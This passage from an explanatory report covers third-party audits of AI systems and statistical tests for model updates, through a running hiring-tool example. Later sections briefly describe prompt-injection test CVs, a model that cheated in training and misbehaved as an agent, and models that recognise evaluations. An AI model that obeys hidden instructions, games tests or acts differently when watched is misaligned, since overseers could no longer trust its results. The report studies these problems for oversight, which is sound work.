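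An update does not trigger an early audit, so a developer that releases a new version every six weeks would release about nine between audits. Before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act does not define "substantially modified", and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The auditor can therefore check whether the developer followed its own rule, but has no statutory threshold to apply.

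Updates can affect which developers are covered, because operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the 10²⁶ threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and it becomes a frontier model.

The Illinois audits also cover a narrow subject, catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A model update that made every hiring tool in the state reject women would fall outside that definition. The employer in the hiring case therefore could not use a clean Illinois audit of the AI developer to judge whether the shortlist is fair.

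Newer legislation in California and Virginia concerns the auditors themselves. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, explains that California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditing organisations. AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state register from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's legislature could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

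Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have produced two texts in Congress. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations" and require large developers to retain one, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are opening the model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights and adding a feature. They do not include retraining the weights behind an alias, as happened with the hiring tool in May, though a developer might have to treat the result as a new model. The Secretary of Commerce could settle the point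 by regulation.

The second text is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits and ongoing assessments among duties that grow with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same threshold as Illinois, 10²⁶ operations, and also includes later modifications. The bill would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk to prevent differing state rules, so it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

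The White House chose a voluntary route. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and once it is in use.
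2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of all of them and sees that the company acts.

The second and fourth layers address the gap the Belfer study found by making someone responsible for a response. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in much the same words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

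### Who pays and who chooses

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails a client may lose the next contract, and a developer can look for a more lenient auditor.

Auditor shopping works even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a hiring tool deserves to fail, and each auditor has a 30 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. A company that hires one auditor gets an undeserved pass 30 per cent of the time. If it can hire three, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only a favourable report, its chance rises to

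1 − 0.7³ = 0.66,

or about two in three. A company that has to register each audit before it starts, and publish every result, loses this advantage.

Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. However, the developer still chooses next year's auditor, and the audit provision does not require it to change auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum would go further and rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the company. Financial auditing has had this conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron and also approved its books, which led to Andersen's collapse. The risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from signing, although the Transparency Coalition cites the case as proof that auditors stake their reputation on each signature.

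Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, such as having developers pay a levy into a common fund and a regulator assign the auditor.

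The White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. One of Desai's examples is a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later assesses them, which nothing in the accord clearly forbids.

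The proposed remedies differ mainly in who would have final authority. Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards. This could produce workable rules quickly, but the companies would write the criteria for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues prefer an accreditation programme run by the evaluation community, in which a body confirms an auditor's competence, together with an "auditor of auditors". The latter would be a nonprofit modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke accreditation. The June draft bill would put a federal agency in charge. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would also have to explain how their methods will keep pace with changes in frontier models, which neither of the other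 plans makes a condition of auditing.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that organisations which both sell evaluations and campaign to make them compulsory have a conflict of interest. He would have commercial evaluators do the testing, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry commission it. The criticism also applies to some of the literature on audits. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of Transluce, METR and Apollo Research, which all evaluate AI models and would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits it recommends. This is a reason to want people outside the field to decide how much auditing the law should require, but not to reject the proposal, since few others know the work well enough to write one.

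Leicht also observes that alarming findings about a new model's capabilities are popular with the media, founders and social media users, so evaluators have a reason to look for those first. A fall of a few points in women's scores after a routine update is unlikely to interest any of these groups.

### Audits that protect companies, and too few auditors

Some supporters of outside scrutiny fear that badly designed audits would leave people worse off. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns that a poorly designed system could miss the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow audit can also shield a company from questions about other problems. A software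 company could have an auditor test one version of its product for one kind of bias, pass, and then show the report to every customer and complainant who asks about anything else.

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the same researchers write that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives than internal review. They also caution that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. To address narrow audits, Desai proposes that every report state what the auditor examined and what was left out. This would help a careful buyer, but a rejected applicant may never see the report, and listing exclusions does not make anyone test them. A regulator would address the problem more directly by setting a minimum scope, including fairness where a system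 makes decisions about people.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix with better rules. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can form consortia or subcontract to fill gaps, and can automate procedures where feasible. Desai proposes pairing technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with assurance professionals, who are used to examining controls and evidence. In one such pairing, the US accountants' professional body, AICPA, and AIUC, a company with a certification scheme for AI agents, have announced a joint service that combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests.

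These responses make the best use of the available auditors but do not quickly add more. Frequent updates make the shortage much worse. One full audit a year for each of the six companies that signed the accord would mean six audits. If each company instead released a new version every six weeks, and every version needed a full audit, auditors would have to complete about 52 a year.

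## Testing an updated version against the approved one

Auditors could not carry out 52 full audits a year, but many updates do not need one. Once an auditor has approved a version of the hiring tool, they can test only whether the next version is worse by more than a stated amount. A few hundred expert judgements can be enough to decide this.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions are equally good and checks for evidence that they are not. A test on twenty CVs will rarely find such evidence, even if the new version is clearly worse. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on security testing with limited resources, warns, "Failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." If auditors treated it as equivalence, a company that wanted its update to pass would do best to test as little as possible.

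Medical researchers compare a new drug with an established one using a non-inferiority test, which reverses the usual starting assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version for prediction models, in which the auditor assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. The auditor sets a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable loss of performance, and calculates an upper bound on the true loss. A 95 per cent bound falls below the true loss in at most 5 per cent of tests. The new model passes only if the bound is below the tolerance. A small test produces a high bound, so an update will fail if the company tests it too little.

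Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Their harmful update lowered a quality score by 0.022 in one of 32 subgroups, just over the tolerance of 0.02. A rule that released any update without statistically significant harm released this one in 99.7 per cent of trials, and a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6 per cent. Harm so close to the tolerance is hard to detect. But they calculated that the first rule would still release an update 56 per cent of the time when the loss was four times the tolerance and the measurements were noisy. The non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

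The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, requires drug companies to justify theirs on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says no rule covers every situation. It consulted until May 2026 on a draft revision of this advice, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). AI researchers have used quite large tolerances. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) allows a loss of two percentage points in accuracy, about the smallest margin its comparisons could resolve. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows three points when it compares compressed models with more precise copies. One compressed model passed easily, but two others narrowly failed, with p-values of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05. All three might have passed with a tolerance of four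 points, so choosing the tolerance afterwards could change the result of an audit.

### A worked example with 200 disagreements

Suppose the software company runs 10,000 CVs through both versions of the hiring tool, and each version answers yes or no to whether the applicant should be shortlisted. The versions disagree on 200 CVs. On the other 9,800 they are both right or both wrong, so those CVs add nothing to the difference between them and nobody has to read them. Experienced recruiters read the 200. With only two possible answers, exactly one version is wrong each time. The recruiters find that the new version is wrong on 120 and the approved version on 80, so errors have risen by

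(120 − 80) / 10,000 = 0.4 percentage points.

The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary from sample to sample, is about √200 / 10,000, or 0.14 points. A one-sided 95 per cent bound adds 1.645 standard errors:

0.4 + 1.645 × 0.14 = 0.63 points.

If the tolerance is 0.5 points, the update fails, even though the best estimate of the loss is below 0.5. It would have passed if the new version had been wrong on 113 or fewer of the 200.

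With a tenth of the data, the company might have found 20 disagreements among 1,000 CVs, with the new version wrong on 12 and the approved one on 8. The estimated loss would be the same, and the difference would not be statistically significant. But the upper bound on the loss would rise to 1.1 points, so the update would fail by a wider margin.

Testing both versions on the same CVs also makes the comparison more precise. If the company had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 CVs, and each had made errors on about 10 per cent, the bound would again have been about 1.1 points, and recruiters would have had to read 20,000 CVs.

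This comparison cannot show whether either version works well. If both wrongly reject the same 1,000 applicants, the comparison misses the errors because those CVs are among the 9,800 that nobody reads. The auditor still needs the original audit to judge how well the versions work and to choose the metric. The company also needs the approved version's answers. If the AI developer has already moved the alias to a new model, the company can use only answers saved before the change.

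A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Kaplan had every model answer each question twice, and on one set of questions the two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about three points. An auditor should therefore run the approved version twice before comparing it with the updated one. If those two runs differ on 150 of the 10,000 CVs, many of the 200 differences between the versions may have nothing to do with the update.

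### Paying only for disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure that runs on live data. Both versions process the same incoming cases, and software counts how often they disagree. To allow for chance, the software uses an upper bound on the disagreement rate. If that bound is below the tolerance, the update passes without anyone labelling cases. For example, if the two versions of the hiring tool disagreed on 0.2 per cent of CVs, the new one could be at most 0.2 percentage points worse, even if it were wrong every time they disagreed.

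When the versions disagree more often, experts label a sample of the disagreements. If they label one in four, each labelled case counts four times. Another AI model may help choose the most suspicious-looking cases. Poor choices waste labels but don't bias the result, as long as every disagreement has a known minimum chance of selection and the selection happens before anyone knows the right answer.

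The procedure also lets the company check the results continuously. With an ordinary 95 per cent bound, a company that checked every day and stopped at the first pass would release too many bad updates. Balachandran uses wider bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. With a 5 per cent error budget, the procedure has at least a 95 per cent chance of never giving a false verdict on a given update, whenever the company stops.

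The number of labels needed grows roughly with (d / t)², where d is the disagreement rate and t is the tolerance. If the auditor doesn't know where the versions disagree, it grows with d / t². The first quantity is d times the second, so knowing where the versions disagree saves the largest share of labels when they rarely do. Balachandran proved that no other method can improve on this growth rate, though one might need fewer labels by a constant factor.

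The main experiments used 715 pairs of original and updated classifiers for text, documents and images. With a tolerance of one point, 56 per cent of the acceptable updates passed without labels. Those with higher disagreement rates needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled every case. The procedure raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 runs where the update lost at least two points, and in none of the 2,406 runs where the update did no harm. Balachandran also tested 70 updates to small language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the error rates stayed within the 5 per cent limit.

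An auditor of the hiring tool would have to check several assumptions:

- The score must depend only on the tool's answer and the right answer. A shortlist decision qualifies, but the quality of a written explanation doesn't.
- Complaints must not influence which cases the experts label. If the company sends them every CV whose applicant complained, the estimate is biased.
- The mix of cases must stay stable. When Balachandran changed it in abrupt bursts, the bounds missed a moving target in 15.9 per cent of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases cut misses to 6.5 per cent of those shorter windows, still slightly over budget.

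The experiments did not include large commercial chatbots. The method is most promising for systems that choose from a fixed set of answers, where it could make it affordable to test every update.

### Twelve tests and six small losses

Over a year, even good tests can let harm through. Suppose the hiring tool has twelve updates and every one is slightly too harmful to accept. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad update by mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

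1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46,

or 46 per cent. This is the worst case, because a harmless update can't cause a false pass. The auditor can avoid the problem by setting an error budget for the whole year. Dividing 5 per cent by twelve gives each test a limit of about 0.42 per cent and keeps the total risk at or below 5 per cent, even if the tests are not independent. The stricter limit requires about two and a half times as many CVs for the same precision.

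If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the auditor can give each one a smaller share of the budget than the last. Under one of Balachandran's schedules, the share is inversely proportional to the square of the update's number. With a budget of 5 per cent, the first update would get about 3 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the twelfth 0.02 per cent. The shares never add up to more than the budget, however many updates follow.

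A company can also push the chance of a harmful version passing above the error limit by trying many versions on the same test data before the audit and submitting whichever passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 harmful candidates. At least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials, and dividing the error limit by 100 reduced this to 3 per cent. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a similar problem in real prediction tasks. When the same data were used to choose and judge an update, between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of accepted updates were no better than the old model on new data. Among updates with apparent gains of half a point or less, 38 to 64 per cent were no better. Judging each update on data not used to choose it, and requiring a clear minimum gain, reduced the overall rate to at most 1.7 per cent.

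Error budgets do not prevent a slow decline. If the tolerance is just above 0.5 points and six updates each lose 0.5, a large enough test can correctly pass every update even though the tool ends up 3 points worse. Balachandran's argument that the shrinking schedule rules out such a decline in one statistical sense applies only to false verdicts, and all six verdicts in this example are correct.

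Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for a series of approvals in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the last, but the newest is much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this for medical AI. Each proposed update made one of two measures of accuracy 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures swapped roles with each update. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values.

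Comparing updates only with the first version can also fail, because an update much worse than the current model can still beat a weak original. In another simulation, where the models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, the policy that used only this comparison performed worst. The policies that controlled the decline required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

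For the hiring tool, the auditor could allow a loss of 0.5 points from the latest version and 1 point from the first. A third loss of 0.5 points would then exceed the second limit. With saved answers from the first version, the auditor can compare later versions with it only on the original CVs, which may no longer resemble those that applicants send.

US medical-device rules set a fixed version for comparison but occasionally allow it to be reset. A manufacturer with an approved plan for changes should show that the modified device will stay as safe and effective as the unmodified one, according to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public briefing. In one common application route, a new device must be compared with the version authorised before any planned changes. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that a modified device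 can become the reference once the agency has cleared it in a later application. The reference therefore changes only after a regulator has reviewed the modifications, but small losses in safety or effectiveness could still accumulate from one clearance to the next.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that the auditor hopes to see none at all. Suppose the auditor hides an instruction in each of 3,000 CVs telling the tool to rank the applicant first, and the tool never obeys. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

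p ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.1 per cent. A tool that handles a million such CVs could still obey the hidden instruction a thousand times. To bring the bound down to 0.01 per cent, the auditor would need 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16 per cent.

The trials have to be independent, but in tests of language models they often aren't. If the auditor writes 30 instructions and rewords each one 100 times, the tool may resist all 100 versions of an instruction for the same reason. Kaplan found that this kind of similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

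Comparing two rare failure rates is even harder. Kaplan calculates that an auditor needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent. Results from an older version do not count towards the new version's total, because the update may have introduced the failure.

### Update opacity

An update can pass all these tests and still confuse the people who use the tool. Ferrario and Hatherley study "update opacity", which occurs when users cannot understand why the same input gives a different result after an update. A recruiter might resubmit a CV that scored well in April and see it rejected in June. Perhaps nobody recorded the reason, or the recruiter can't see the document that explains it, or the document is too technical to use.

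A drop to a lower trustworthiness level should prompt a review, but many updates change what users should expect without changing the system's level. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore add a disclosure threshold. The provider takes the measurements listed in the system's trustworthiness profile and calculates how much they have changed since first deployment, for example by adding up the absolute changes. If the total exceeds the threshold, the provider tells users.

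| Measurement | At first deployment | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's impact ratio | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.02 |
| Agreement with recruiters | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Share of applicants who understand the explanation | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The total change in this invented example is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.04, the company would have to tell employers about the change, even though the tool now agrees with recruiters more often. Telling them makes sense because improvements also affect when recruiters should overrule the tool.

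Their main example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. After eight months of use, a software upgrade changes the output of the hospital's CT scanners, and the provider retrains the system on newer scans. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often. Ferrario and Hatherley propose showing doctors a short on-screen notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with a summary one click away, and keeping a full record for auditors.

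They then imagine that, four days after the update, a doctor who does not know about it keeps observing a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. A notice that the hospital had to acknowledge would make it much clearer who was responsible for passing on the information.

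The threshold would catch the change in this example only if the profile measured recommendations by age, because overall accuracy would barely change. Comparing every update with the first deployment catches slow drift, but after one large change, every later version may exceed the threshold even if nothing else has changed. The provider could avoid repeated notices by comparing each update with the last change it disclosed, while the auditor continues to measure quality against the first approved version. Ferrario and Hatherley leave measurements and thresholds to be chosen case by case, and they have not yet tested whether such notices help users.

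### Averages that hide harm to a group

The stroke system's overall accuracy improved while its advice changed for elderly patients. Overall accuracy in a paired test can also hide changes in individual decisions. Suppose the two versions of the hiring tool again disagree on 200 of 10,000 CVs, and each is wrong on 100 of them. Their overall accuracy is the same, even though 200 applicants get a different decision.

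| Applicants | CVs | New version wrong | Approved version wrong | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45 and over | 2,000 | 35 | 5 | +1.5 points |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 65 | 95 | −0.4 points |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The overall upper bound is 0.23 points, so the update passes with a tolerance of 0.5 points, although it makes 30 more errors on the CVs of older women. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary tests in 2026, harmful training lowered a model's score for turning down unneeded resources and power by about 18 points but did not change its overall score across seven traits.

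Zhang and colleagues require the new version to pass a separate test for every group named in advance, and keep the old version if it fails any of them. The auditor doesn't need to divide the 5 per cent error limit among the groups, because a harmful update can be approved only by passing the test for a group it harms. But each group needs enough data. Even if each version had made 20 errors among the 2,000 older women, the upper bound for that group would have been 0.52 points, and the update would have failed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with about 36 test images for each handwritten digit, an update raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 per cent, but none of the versions they proposed for release passed. Separate tests can therefore block good updates when groups are small, and they can't protect a group that nobody named in advance.

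### Test cases that leak into training

A paired test is fair only if neither version was trained on the answers. If the AI developer includes the auditor's CVs and the recruiters' decisions in the new version's training data, that version may memorise those answers without getting better at judging other applicants. In the example with 120 and 80 errors, suppose the new version memorised the right answer to 50 of the 120 CVs it would otherwise have got wrong. It would then make 70 errors to the approved version's 80, the upper bound on the loss would fall from 0.63 to 0.1 points, and the update would pass easily.

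*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) examines a related kind of leakage, in heart-disease models whose input data reveal part of the answer. The leakage effect was about ten times the paper's tolerance for comparing models. A leak of that size would exceed any reasonable tolerance, though the paper does not show how often commercial language models have seen their test cases.

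Test results can also mislead when a model has been trained on material that merely resembles the test. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

The auditor can prevent such leaks by writing new, secret test CVs after the model's training has finished and using each set only once. This also stops a company from tuning its tool to the test. Both versions must process the new set, so the approved version has to remain available. Sending the CVs through the developer's API may reveal them, so the auditor should get a written promise that the developer will not train on them. The auditor should also vary the kind of task, since new questions in the old format would have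 missed the behaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Some models can recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all of them, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

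Kaplan's own questions looked very much like a test, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, but the most artificial-looking ones showed no more or less change than the others. Auditors often cannot check a model's reasoning for signs that it recognized a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to exclude several models from that analysis because their full reasoning could not be read.

If both versions behave better in tests than in use, and by the same amount, the comparison between them may still be right. But an update that makes the model better at recognising tests could make the new version look safer than the approved one when it is less safe. Larger models tend to be better at recognising tests, so an auditor should be more suspicious when an update brings in a larger model.

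A model's settings can also hide a change, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. In Kaplan's model with harmful training, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning cut the gap with the comparison model from 21 points to 5. An auditor should test every reasoning setting that employers can choose.

The new version is least likely to recognize that it is being tested when the test uses real cases. Before releasing it, the software company can send the CVs of actual applicants to both versions, compare their answers and use only those of the approved version. The new version then sees the same kind of input as it would in use, but its mistakes do not affect anyone. This works well for a tool that scores one document at a time, but less well for an agent that sends emails or changes files, because the company would have to simulate the results of the agent's actions, and the model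 might notice.

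## Reviewing each model or overseeing the whole organisation

A paired test shows whether one update made the hiring tool worse, but not whether the software company will test the next update or whether anyone at the AI developer considers how its models are used in hiring before releasing a new one. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the companies as well as the tool.

| | Review-oriented approach | Systemic approach |
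|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | One version of a model or system | The people, procedures and records behind every version |
| When | Before release, on fixed dates or after a change | On repeated visits to the organisation, sometimes with access in between |
| What a pass means | This version met the criteria in the tests | The organisation has a working way to find and correct failures |
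| What a pass leaves open | Whether later versions meet the criteria | Whether the version in use meets them |

Jakob Mökander, who studies AI auditing, makes a similar distinction between technology-oriented audits, which test what a system produces for different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which assess whether a provider's quality management is adequate. In his view, the two lines of research seldom engage with each other, and a workable audit needs both. The systemic approach is slightly broader than his process-oriented audit because it also includes institutions outside the provider. A process audit of the software company alone could miss the AI developer, which caused the May update.

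The AI Act combines the two approaches. A provider of a high-risk system must show that the product meets the requirements, and Article 17 also requires it to run a quality management system with procedures for managing modifications. When the software company assesses its own hiring tool, it has to check both the tool and the quality management system.

Organisations, like models, change between audits, and an auditor who certifies an organisation visits only at set times. If the software company passes in March and dismisses its testing team in April, its certificate is out of date.

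### China's filing system

China reviews many generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do so, then submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the file and, according to press reports in 2024, put long lists of questions to the models. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

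China's system, a government review rather than a third-party audit, shows how governance by review works on a large scale. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document with pass marks, covering 31 risks that include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and content that conflicts with official values.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
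|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The 90 per cent mark is less strict than it looks, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Chance also affects results near the mark. If 89 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable in the long run, it will reach 90 per cent on a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

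Even so, the scheme has strengths. Testers have a definite object to test, two testers can compare their figures, and the regulator reaches a decision that everyone can understand. A company may not launch without approval. The regulator publishes a list of approved services, and an app built on one of them must display the model's name and filing number.

The rules on updates are much looser than the rules on launches:

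- Under 2022 rules on algorithms, which also govern these filings, a company has ten working days to report a change in the details it filed. The report can therefore arrive after the change.
- Under 2018 rules on internet services, a company must repeat the security assessment if new technology greatly changes how a service works and, with it, the service's power to influence opinion.
- Under the 2024 document, a company needs a policy for updates and must repeat its own assessment after an "important" one. The document gives numbers for passing the tests but none for deciding which updates are important.

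After launch, the company largely decides whether a new review is due, much as the software company does under the AI Act. The public list doesn't help outsiders check, because it gives just a service's name, company, filing number and date. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public in August 2023, then introduced version 4.0 of the underlying model that October and version 4.5 in March 2025. A customer who looks up the chatbot's filing number can't tell which version the officials examined.

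The Chinese tests would also do little to help a rejected job applicant. They measure what a chatbot writes, and a model could pass all three while scoring women's CVs lower than men's. An employer's internal hiring tool may fall outside the Interim Measures, because they exempt organisations that do not offer their service to the public.

### What an auditor checks in a management system

A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies the idea to organisations that develop or use AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. EN 18286, the European quality-management standard, is meant for providers that must comply with the AI Act.

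*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation by three employees of the British certification company BSI, explains how EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 covers how responsibly an organisation governs AI, while EN 18286 covers a defined set of AI systems and whether the provider's procedures keep each of them in line with the Act throughout its life. The presentation describes EN 18286 as two layers in one standard, with one set of clauses on management, planning and staff and another on the design, testing, release and monitoring of each product.

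An auditor of the software company would look at three subjects in particular.

| Subject | Evidence from the software company | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control | The full record of one recent change, including its tests and who approved it | The organisation controls planned changes and reviews the effects of unintended ones | Separate clauses on changes to AI systems and on suppliers |
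| Incident handling | One complaint, traced from the applicant to the correction | A plan for telling users about incidents | Also covers reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
| Responsibility | The name of the person who can stop a release, and a case in which that person did | Defined roles and authority | Defined roles and authority for meeting the Act's requirements |

The entries for EN 18286 follow the October 2025 draft, in the edition that the Slovenian standards institute issued.

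The most revealing check is to follow one real change from start to finish. Suppose the software company rewrote an instruction in February. The auditor asks who requested the change, which CVs the engineers tested it on, what the results were, who approved the release and what happened to the impact ratio afterwards. If the test results are dated after the release, the company is not following its written procedure.

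The clause on suppliers matters most for the May update. The software company cannot control when the developer releases a model, but it can call a fixed snapshot, read the developer's notices and test any replacement before using it. An auditor who examined the company's purchasing in March would have seen that it was calling an alias, and could have reported the weakness two months before the new model scored any applicants.

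Responsibility at the AI developer is harder to establish, because many people in a large company can advise on a release without anyone being accountable for it. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models addresses this by requiring providers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this requirement. Roughly, a senior manager owns a risk, a risk team supports and monitors that manager, auditors check that the arrangements work, and part of the board oversees the whole process. Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This prevents a manager who is eager to release a model from being the only judge of its safety. But the code deals with systemic risk, so a developer can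 fill all four roles without making anyone responsible for how a new model scores CVs.

### What the two standards leave out

Neither certificate shows that a product works. Naderi and colleagues say that EN 18286 is not a conformity assessment procedure for products, although CEN-CENELEC announced it with the sentence "This standard changes everything". Their presentation may reflect BSI's interests, since the company sells certificates and tests. They state on one slide that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party conformity assessment. That is wrong for the hiring tool, which its provider can assess alone.

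ISO/IEC 42001 has larger gaps for a company preparing for the AI Act. Naderi and colleagues found that it contains nothing on a strategy for legal compliance or on reporting serious incidents, and that an organisation can choose among many of its controls. Nannini and colleagues object more fundamentally that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation itself, while EN 18286 manages risk to people outside it. This overstates the contrast, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI systems affect individuals and society. However, the organisation has considerable freedom in deciding how to respond to the results. For example, a software company could record that its tool may disadvantage older women, accept the risk and remain certified.

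EN 18286 also has a gap for rented models, because the AI developer does not provide a high-risk system and so has no duty to have this kind of quality system. If it adopted the standard voluntarily, Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess about 47 per cent of the clauses as written and another 37 per cent after reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent, which includes monitoring after release, would have no content because it depends on duties that the company does not have. They warn that a certificate would then mean almost nothing, since the standard defines quality as meeting the legal requirements.

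### How often the certifier returns

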